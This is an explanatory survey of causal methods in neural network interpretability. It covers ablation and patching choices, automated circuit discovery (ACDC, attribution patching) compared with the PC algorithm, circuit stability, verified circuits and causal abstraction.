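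Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that some popular causal questions should not be asked without more detail. They objected that observational studies of obesity and mortality never specify which interventions on body mass index they are comparing. Exercise and surgery might bring someone to the same index but affect survival differently. Pearl disagreed in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, arguing that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can manipulate the cause, and that manipulations are only a convenient way to study them. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a continuing debate about which interventions count as well defined.

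Setting a head's output to a particular vector is a definite intervention, and the program determines the resulting output. "Remove this head" is ambiguous because it doesn't name a vector. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) require that the replacement contain no information about the current input, which they call total ablation. Every constant vector meets that requirement, as does every random vector drawn independently of the input, but the network can respond differently to each.

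### What each replacement measures

Suppose a component outputs 10 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural. Both are equally common, so the output carries one bit of information. A later layer subtracts 11 and uses the result to choose a verb, where −1 favours "is" and +1 favours "are". The table shows the average squared error in this result under six replacements. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the component's output.

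| Method | Replacement | Value here | Error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | 0 | 122 | How well does the model work without anything the component adds? |
| Mean ablation | the component's average over a dataset | 11 | 1 | How well does it work without whatever varies across that dataset? |
| Resample ablation | its value on a random input | 10 or 12 | 2 | What happens if this component processes an unrelated input? |
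| Patching from a paired prompt | its value on a matched prompt | the other value | 4 | What depends on the feature that differs between the prompts? |
| Noise | its own value plus random noise | 10 or 12, plus noise | 9 | How well does the model work with blurred information? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that does least damage | 11 | 1 | How well could the model work without this component's information about the input? |

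Zero ablation makes the later layer compute −11 for every sentence, so the model strongly favours "is". Nearly all the damage comes from losing the constant offset of 11 that the later layer relies on, but a researcher could wrongly conclude that the component's function is to promote "are".

Mean ablation gives the same value as optimal ablation here only because the later layer is linear. The component never outputs the mean, 11, on a real sentence. If another layer responded the same way to 10 and 12 but differently to 11, mean ablation would disrupt it, even though that layer doesn't use the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The mean also depends on the dataset, and would be 10 if all the sentences had singular subjects.

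### Noise and swapped prompts

In the first systematic comparison for language models, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared ways to corrupt the prompt. One was the method used in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's embeddings. The other replaces the subject with a similar one, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum".

One experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when the corruption was noise, but that peak hardly stood out with swapped prompts. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Facts therefore look much less localized in the middle layers under swapped prompts, an equally reasonable corruption.

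Results from the indirect-object task suggest why. On ordinary prompts, the name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. Replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with the other name reverses the two names' roles but keeps this pattern. Adding noise to that word instead split the name movers' attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the output of the S-inhibition heads, which guide the name movers, then recovered 49 percent of the lost logit difference, compared with 104 percent when the name was replaced.

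Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks the mechanism itself because such embeddings never occur in training. They called this evidence tentative and did not claim that the earlier results were illusions. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapped prompts gave sharper peaks than noise did. They recommended using swapped prompts wherever suitable pairs exist and noise otherwise.

### Deleting information and supplying false information

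Li and Janson explain such differences by separating deletion, which removes information the model needs, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing either makes the network treat the input as a different one or contradicts what the other components carry. In the example, deletion accounts for an error of 1, since no constant can do better. Spoofing accounts for the remaining 121 under zero ablation and for half the error under resampling, which supplies the wrong number half the time.

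To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace component $A$ with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the ordinary output, $M_A(X,a)$ is the output with $A$ set to $a$, $D$ is the set of task inputs, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the mean. No other total ablation can have a lower expected loss, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

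On the indirect-object task, the loss from optimal ablation of the median component was 11.1 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0 percent of that from mean ablation and 17.7 percent of that from resampling. If optimal ablation comes close to measuring deletion alone, most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked components most like paired prompts did, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

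They also searched for circuits of 1,000 connections, ablating everything outside each circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuits had 32 percent lower loss than with paired prompts, 62 percent lower than with mean ablation and 88 percent lower than with resampling. The comparison favors optimal ablation, because the method chooses its constants to minimize the same loss. Although the constants cannot carry information about the particular sentence, they can carry information about the task, for example by making names more likely in general. A circuit can then score well without the parts that normally lead the model to predict a name.

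Li and Janson also support optimal ablation by using it to score a circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand through a careful study of the mechanism. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent lower loss than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the hand-built one had 84 to 85 percent lower loss. Li and Janson take the hand-built circuit's good score under optimal ablation as support for their measure. But that assumes the circuit is nearly right, and the circuit failed the strictest completeness tests that Wang and colleagues gave it.

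Their results on factual recall are stronger evidence. They repeated causal tracing with an optimized constant in place of the subject's embeddings. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2 percent. They had trained the constant to make restoration work well, so a higher peak is unsurprising. But that training doesn't explain why the average recovery for groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0 percent with noise to 1.7 percent with the constant. The constant separated the layers that matter from the others more clearly than noise did.

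### One circuit with many scores

The replacement also affects circuit faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

- the level of detail, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths;
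- the replacement value;
- which token positions to ablate;
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

No two of the seven earlier studies they examined made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues reported 87 percent for the indirect-object circuit, using mean ablation of heads at specified token positions. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices, some scores were above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and others were below zero, meaning that it favours the wrong name. Replacing mean ablation with resampling lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every position. Ablating connections at the specified positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100 percent.

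The order of the arithmetic also affected the scores. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores, because a few prompts score in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

The choice of replacement can change which circuit is correct, as it does in a compiled transformer that outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three search algorithms that relied on resampling, and none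 of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation is part of defining the task. They recommend zero ablation for someone who wants the indirect-object circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation for someone who takes that decision as given. The second recommendation follows because the mean keeps whatever the prompts have in common. The first is less secure. Zero ablation removes the decision mechanism, but it also removes every constant offset, so the resulting circuit will include components that matter only because later layers depend on their usual output.

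### Activations outside the normal range

Resampling and swapped prompts use only values that the network has produced, but they can still put it in an abnormal state because a patched run combines values from two runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$, with coordinates measured from its centre. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. Only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

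Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence in three common kinds of intervention on real models, including replacing activations with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Some divergence from natural activations is harmless. If later layers use only whether a value is above 11, changing that value from 12 to 15 has no effect on them. More generally, a change $v$ is harmless to claims about a function $\psi$ as a whole if $\psi(x+v)=\psi(x)$ for every natural activation $x$. The same change may still undermine a claim about a step inside $\psi$.

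Harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of that kind. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. The first or second unit is active on natural class A inputs, no unit is active on class B inputs, and the third is never active. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to two class B activations:

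| | Activation after the intervention | Outputs of the three units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class B input | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched activations now count as class A. The first does so only through the third unit, which the network never uses on natural inputs, and the second through a unit the network also uses for natural class A inputs. The two are equally far from the natural class A activations, so distance can't distinguish the right mechanism from the wrong one. A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until it combines with some other context. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

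Researchers tried training interventions to stay close to natural activations. In a small artificial network, this reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99 percent. But they warn that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and they had no general method for recognizing harmful cases.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test methods for detecting interventions that work through them. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off shows which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance from the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The interventions that worked through a planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

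Their own test forces neurons downstream of the patch to stay within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when the pathway used unusual combinations of ordinary values.

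In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the test flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30 percent on one grammar task, for a learned intervention that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the most obvious directions. The low figures are reassuring about ordinary patching, but the test could miss pathways that work through unusual combinations.

### Stating and justifying the choice

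Recognizing the ambiguity has resolved some disagreements. In the compiled transformer, the algorithms' results conflicted with the supposed correct answer only because the two were based on different ablations. A researcher who states the replacement value and the dataset defines an exact experiment that others can repeat.

Researchers still disagree about what should replace a removed activation. Zhang and Nanda prefer activations from swapped prompts, Li and Janson prefer optimized constants, and Miller and colleagues think the choice should depend on the research question. Researchers also kept using zero ablation despite its known problems. Li and Janson list four studies from 2023 and 2024 that used it after Wang and colleagues had objected that zero is arbitrary.

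Authors usually state what they did, since Miller and colleagues could identify all six choices for each of the seven studies. A reader also needs to know why the chosen replacement suits the claim, but neither survey recorded whether authors explained this.

A network researcher can also try several replacements and report the range of effects, as Spirtes and Scheines recommended for cholesterol, because each additional replacement requires only more forward passes. If zero ablation does great damage and mean ablation does little, later layers probably rely on the component's constant offset. If resampling does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage comes from misleading information in the resampled activations.

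## Causal discovery and automated circuit discovery

After choosing a replacement value, a researcher still has to decide which of a network's thousands of connections to test. Researchers in causal discovery, a branch of statistics, face a related search problem when they try to recover a causal graph from data without knowing its arrows in advance.

### The PC algorithm

A classic method is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes, co-author of the cholesterol example, and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991. The name comes from their first names. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe how it works:

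1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. For each joined pair, test whether the two variables are independent, then whether they are independent given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. If some set of variables makes them independent, delete the edge and record that separating set.
3. Wherever two unjoined variables $X$ and $Y$ share a neighbour $Z$, check whether $Z$ is in their separating set. If it isn't, point both edges at $Z$.
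4. Orient any other edge for which the opposite direction would create a loop or a new pair of converging arrows.

Suppose fires cause smoke, smoke sets off an alarm, and we have only records of when each occurred. All three pairs are correlated, so the first tests delete no edges. But once we know whether there was smoke, fire carries no further information about the alarm. PC therefore deletes the edge between fire and alarm and records smoke as the separating set. Step 3 adds no arrows, so the result is the undirected chain fire – smoke – alarm. The data would show the same independence if the alarm caused the smoke and the smoke caused the fire, or if smoke caused both the fire and the alarm.

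Now suppose burglaries and earthquakes each set off an alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent without conditioning on anything, so their separating set is empty. Because the alarm is not in that set, PC correctly points both edges at the alarm.

The algorithm relies on four assumptions:

- The causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect.
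- The causal faithfulness assumption: every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. (This has nothing to do with circuit faithfulness.)
- No hidden variable is a common cause of two measured ones.
- The statistical tests give the right answers.

If all four assumptions hold, PC finds the right edges. It cannot choose among graphs with the same independences, so it finds the direction of exactly those edges that point the same way in all of them.

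Averin and colleagues show how causal faithfulness can fail. Let $X$ affect $Z$ directly and also through $Y$:

$$Y = \alpha X + \epsilon_Y,\qquad Z = \beta Y - \alpha\beta X + \epsilon_Z.$$

The two effects cancel, leaving $Z = \beta\epsilon_Y + \epsilon_Z$, which is independent of $X$. PC would therefore wrongly delete the edge between $X$ and $Z$, with an empty separating set. It would then point both remaining edges at $Y$, reversing the true arrow from $Y$ to $Z$.

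Exact cancellation has probability zero in a randomly drawn model, but near-cancellation is still a problem because a finite dataset may not reveal a very weak dependence. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) generated random nonlinear models and checked whether every dependence implied by the graph produced a correlation above a cutoff. With only six variables and sparse graphs, about half the models passed at a cutoff of 0.03, and a fifth passed at 0.1.

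### ACDC

Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC, also starts with a full graph and deletes edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed it to automate the long series of patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. The researcher picks a task, pairs of base and source inputs, a level of detail for the graph and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then does the following:

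1. Set the candidate circuit $H$ equal to the network's full computational graph $G$.
2. Go through the nodes in reverse order, starting at the output.
3. For each edge into the current node, run the base input with that edge carrying its value from the source input. Edges deleted earlier also carry their source values.
4. Call the circuit without this edge $H_{\text{new}}$, and delete the edge permanently if

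$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full network's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts. It is zero when the two are identical.

One test was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC left out most of it.

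The threshold limits how much each deletion can add to the divergence, but not the total. In a small model that completes Python documentation, ACDC with $\tau = 0.095$ kept 34 of 1,377 edges. With 1,343 deletions each adding up to 0.095, the divergence could have reached 128. It was actually 1.2, close to the 1.1 of a 37-edge circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. But on average, both circuits score wrong completions above the right one, unlike the full model. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 fixed this but kept 258 edges.

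### How the two searches compare

| | PC | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | every pair joined, no directions | the network's actual connections, with directions |
| Evidence | passive observations | interventions |
| An edge goes if | its two variables are independent given some others | patching it raises the divergence by less than $\tau$ |
| Orientation | inferred where possible | already known |
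| Result | the graph behind the data, up to equivalence | a small subgraph that roughly reproduces one behaviour |
| Guarantee | correct under the four assumptions | none that the circuit is the smallest or the only one |

When PC deletes an edge, we therefore infer that neither variable directly causes the other, whereas an edge that ACDC deletes still exists in the network. ACDC's deletion shows only that the behaviour being studied persists without that edge on the prompts tested, given everything already deleted.

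Conmy and colleagues did not draw on causal discovery. They write that causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations, inspired their work, and describe ACDC as running a simple causal scrubbing test for each deletion. They cite Pearl's textbook and earlier work on mediation, but nothing by Spirtes or Glymour. In hindsight, ACDC resembles PC, but it was not built on PC's theory, and nobody had to state the assumptions under which the search would succeed.

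### Replacing patches with gradients

ACDC needs a new forward pass for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. It assumes that the output measure $L$ changes in a straight line as an activation moves from its base value $e_b$ to its source value $e_s$:

$$L\big(b \mid do(E=e_s)\big) - L(b) \;\approx\; (e_s-e_b)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e=e_b}.$$

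One forward pass on each input gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every activation in the network. Nanda estimates that this makes patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster. The approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends the approximation for generating hypotheses that slower methods can check.

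In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the formula to edges and kept those with the largest absolute scores, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). Its circuits matched hand-found ones about as well as ACDC's did, or better. But in the Python model, the scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the real patching effects they were meant to approximate, and were about twice as large on average. Agreement with a hand-found circuit is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

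The gradient at one point can be zero even when patching has a large effect. Suppose $L = \min(z, 1)$, and the activation $z$ is 2 on the base input and 0 on the source input. Patching $z$ lowers $L$ from 1 to 0, but $L$ is flat at $z = 2$, so EAP gives a score of zero. Using KL divergence as the metric causes the same problem for every edge, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero.

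Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two inputs in several proportions, runs the network on each blend, and averages the gradients:

$$(z'-z)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial z}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the base and source inputs, $z$ and $z'$ are the corresponding activations, and the gradient is taken where the edge enters the next component. They use $m=5$. If $z$ in the example changes linearly with the input, the five gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimated change is −0.8, while the true change is −1. On many of their six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits that preserved more of the model's behaviour than EAP's circuits did, though circuits found with real patching sometimes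 preserved more than either.

Another drawback of scoring edges separately is that the highest-scoring edges may not form a working circuit together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of the same size in models with more than 160 million parameters. EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent. This is a good reason to keep using ACDC, the slower method, where there is enough compute to run it.

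### Where greedy deletion fails

ACDC depends on something like causal faithfulness. It assumes that if the network uses an edge for the behaviour, patching that edge will make a noticeable difference at the moment ACDC tests it. Redundancy violates this assumption. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads each output 1 and an MLP computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y),$$

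where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is an OR gate, so the output stays at 1 if either head is set to zero. ACDC deletes whichever head it tests first, and then has to keep the other. A researcher reading the result would conclude that the network relies on one head.

The order of testing decides which head survives. Conmy and colleagues noticed an effect of order in an experiment on induction, and *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that order significantly affects ACDC's performance. The original PC algorithm had a similar weakness, which Diego Colombo and Marloes Maathuis fixed in 2014 by updating the list of neighbours only after finishing all tests with separating sets of a given size. The same fix would not help ACDC with an OR gate. If ACDC tested both heads before deleting either, it would find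 that neither is necessary and delete both, and the behaviour would disappear.

EAP also gives both heads a score of zero here, because the gate is flat when both are on. EAP-IG gives each head about half the credit, because blending the inputs turns both heads down together and the gate responds over half of that range. That is a more sensible answer, but it no longer estimates the effect of patching one head.

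Cancellation has the opposite effect and makes the search keep too much. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two binary inputs and six components, whose outputs are

$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad 0.$$

The network combines them with XOR ($\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1\oplus x_2$, so the network's output is just $x_2$. The first component alone would give the same output. But removing one member of a cancelling pair leaves the other uncancelled, which changes the output. Greedy deletion, working backwards from the last component, therefore removes only the 0 and keeps the other five.

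In Pearl's terms, the researcher still has an advantage over someone running PC. In the equations above where $X$ has no overall effect on $Z$, patching only the direct edge from $X$ to $Z$ would reveal both effects. But a greedy search never tries most combinations of patches.

The choice of outcome measure can also hide parts whose effects cancel. When ACDC searched for the indirect-object circuit using the logit difference, it could not recover the negative name movers, because deleting them increases that difference. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, in circuits with hundreds of edges.

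### Unstable circuits

If redundant edges can replace one another, small changes in the data may change which ones a search selects. Chen and colleagues attribute differences in circuits between runs to OR gates that were only partly detected.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found by EAP and its variants vary. They used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, on tasks involving indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and later years. For each setting, they drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means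 sharing about 72 percent of their edges.

The search settings mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the later-year task, with only three edges in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so the two are about equally good by this measure.

Some of this instability may come from poor circuits. On the other two tasks, every circuit that Méloux and colleagues list for the same model disagreed with that model on at least 69 percent of inputs. Differences among such poor circuits are weak evidence that good circuits would also differ.

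They also computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, without the gradient approximation, and found that an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average. With EAP the variation often exceeded the average. They call the effect "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". But the average can still be reliable, because an effect that varies by half its mean would have a standard error of less than 2 percent of that mean over 1,000 prompts. Much of the instability could instead arise when the search uses the scores to select which edges to keep, since a tiny change can swap two edges with similar scores. Méloux and colleagues agree that this step amplifies small fluctuations, and acknowledge that instability alone doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index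 is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings.

Better scores can make circuits more consistent across prompt samples. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) weight each gradient by how far the activation moves from one blend to the next, whereas EAP-IG weights every step equally. Their circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

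The circuit found can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups. Méloux and colleagues had found that paraphrasing changed circuits fairly little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799, but they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist. If so, averaging over templates would mix several mechanisms, and collecting more data would estimate the mixture more precisely without separating them.

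### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues replace tests on sample inputs with mathematical proof. They place a copy of the candidate circuit beside the full network and give both to a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. It can certify two properties:

- Input robustness: the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's for every input in the region, for example every image that differs only slightly from a given one.
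- Patching robustness: the outputs stay that close whatever values the rest of the network contributes, as long as some input in a chosen region could produce those values.

They also prove that if adding components to an acceptable circuit never makes it unacceptable, greedy deletion ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed. The XOR example violates this condition, because adding one copy of $x_1$ to a correct circuit makes it incorrect. Requiring both kinds of robustness satisfies the condition, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that any mixture of achievable activations is also achievable.

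Such a circuit may not be unique. In the OR gate, either head alone is a minimal circuit, so proving that one is minimal would not reveal the other. Hadad and colleagues also have an algorithm that can find the smallest circuit overall, but the two circuits here are the same size.

They tested the method on small image classifiers from the verification literature, including networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The circuits had about 5 to 66 neurons or image filters. When the search tested circuits only on sample inputs, between 9.5 and 46.5 percent were robust across the whole input region. The certified circuits were all robust and only slightly larger. On the CIFAR-10 images, certifying input robustness raised the average time per circuit from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, so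 none of these guarantees yet applies to the language-model circuits discussed above.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee about the data instead. It combines searches on randomly thinned versions of the dataset and abstains on components where the result is unclear. The remaining decisions provably stay the same if someone edits the dataset by up to a stated amount. This directly addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured, but a stable circuit can still be incomplete. For example, a search that always tests the two heads of an OR gate in the same order will return the same head every time and miss the other.

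## When a simple causal model summarizes a complex one

Finding a circuit identifies the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. Someone who claims that a network adds two numbers and then adds a third has to connect a few meaningful variables with thousands of activations.

Philosophers ask more generally when a causal claim about large-scale variables is true of a system made of small-scale ones. A litre of gas contains about $10^{22}$ molecules, but we can say that heating it raises its pressure without mentioning any of them. A coarse description can even be better than a detailed one. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. But some coarse variables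 have no definite effects. For example, the effect of raising total cholesterol on heart disease depends on which kind of cholesterol rises.

### Intervening, then summarizing

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proposed a formal answer called exact transformation. It compares a detailed low-level model with a coarse high-level one, each with a set of allowed interventions. A function $\tau$ turns every low-level state into a high-level state, for example by calculating a temperature from the motions of molecules. A second function, $\omega$, matches each low-level intervention $i$ with a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed $i$,

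$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_H^{\,do(\omega(i))}.$$

On the left, we intervene on the detailed system and then summarize the result. On the right, we summarize the intervention and then carry it out in the high-level model. Both must give the same probability distribution over high-level states.

The map $\omega$ must meet two conditions. Every allowed high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that someone could carry it out. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, the matching high-level interventions must not conflict.

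Averages are a simple case. Suppose

$$Y_1 = 2X_1 + X_2,\qquad Y_2 = X_1 + 2X_2.$$

Setting $(X_1, X_2)$ to $(1,3)$ gives $(Y_1,Y_2) = (5,7)$, and setting it to $(2,2)$ gives $(6,6)$. In both cases, the $X$s average 2 and the $Y$s average 6. In general, the average of the $Y$s is three times the average of the $X$s, so a model with only the two averages predicts the effect correctly. This works because $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same total influence on the $Y$s. If we change the second equation to $Y_2 = X_1$, the same two settings give $Y$ averages of 3 and 4, so the average of the $X$s no longer has a definite effect on the average of the $Y$s.

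### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that exact transformation ignores differences that matter, partly because probabilities can hide them. In the earlier models A and B, coin flips decide who recovers. The models are exact transformations of each other because they give the same probabilities for every experiment, but the treatment affects individual patients only in model B.

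The other problem is that the freedom to choose $\omega$ lets someone match interventions that have little in common. *Neural Causal Abstractions* describes a high-level model that still counts as an exact transformation after losing one of its causal links.

Beckers and Halpern therefore defined a series of stricter relations, each adding a requirement to the one before:

| Relation | What it requires |
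|---|---|
| Exact transformation | both routes give the same probabilities |
| Uniform transformation | this holds whatever the probabilities of the background conditions |
| Abstraction | $\tau$ alone determines which interventions match |
| Strong abstraction | the high-level model allows every intervention on its variables |
| Constructive abstraction | each high-level variable summarizes its own separate group of low-level variables |

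Under the definition of abstraction and those that follow it, fixing some low-level variables counts as setting a high-level variable $Y$ to $y$ only if the low-level states still possible correspond to exactly the high-level states in which $Y=y$. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model records only each group's total. Forcing one person to vote yes still allows every total from 1 to 33 in that person's group, so it doesn't match any intervention on the total.

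Constructive abstraction is the version that researchers apply to neural networks. Each high-level variable corresponds to its own set of activations, and the high-level model omits any activations left over. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic kind of causal abstraction, though *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions without this grouping.

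Few scientific summaries are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a climate model that Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues learned from wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. One of the model's high-level states corresponded to El Niño, but its predictions were only approximately right. The ideal gas law is also inaccurate for real gases, but it is still extremely useful.

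Beckers and colleagues measure the quality of an approximation by its largest error, while Geiger and colleagues also allow an average. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a high-level model keeps only the last digits of two numbers and predicts the last digit of their sum by adding them, so that 7 and 8 give 15 instead of 5. The model is off by 10 whenever the digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. Its largest error is therefore 10, but its average error over all pairs is 4.5.

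### A test for neural networks

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned constructive abstraction into an experiment. Its introductory example is a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = a + b$, stores it at some location $L$, and then adds $c$.

Suppose the base input is $(1,2,3)$ and the source input is $(4,5,6)$. In the high-level model, $S$ is set to its source value, $4 + 5 = 9$, and adding the base value of $c$, which is 3, gives 12. The researcher then runs the network on the base input but replaces the activation at $L$ with the one from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the output should also be 12.

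Other hypotheses predict different outputs. The network would still output 6 if it did not use $L$, and it would output 15 if $L$ stored the sum of all three digits. It would output 9 if $L$ stored only $a$ or only $b$. Another source input, such as $(4,7,6)$, would distinguish those two cases.

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. Suppose the network gives the predicted output for every pair, both when we patch the first location and when we patch a second location that stores $c$. Then the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

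With this procedure, the researcher does not need to know in advance which vector at $L$ means 9, because a vector stands for whatever value $S$ has on the input that produced it. If two inputs produce the same vector but have different values of $S$, the rule gives that vector two conflicting values, and the hypothesis is false. The rule also gives no meaning to vectors that the network never produces.

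An ordinary activation patch shows how much the output depends on a location. In causal abstraction, the high-level model also predicts what the output should be after the patch. A researcher can therefore find that a location affects the output but does not store the proposed variable.

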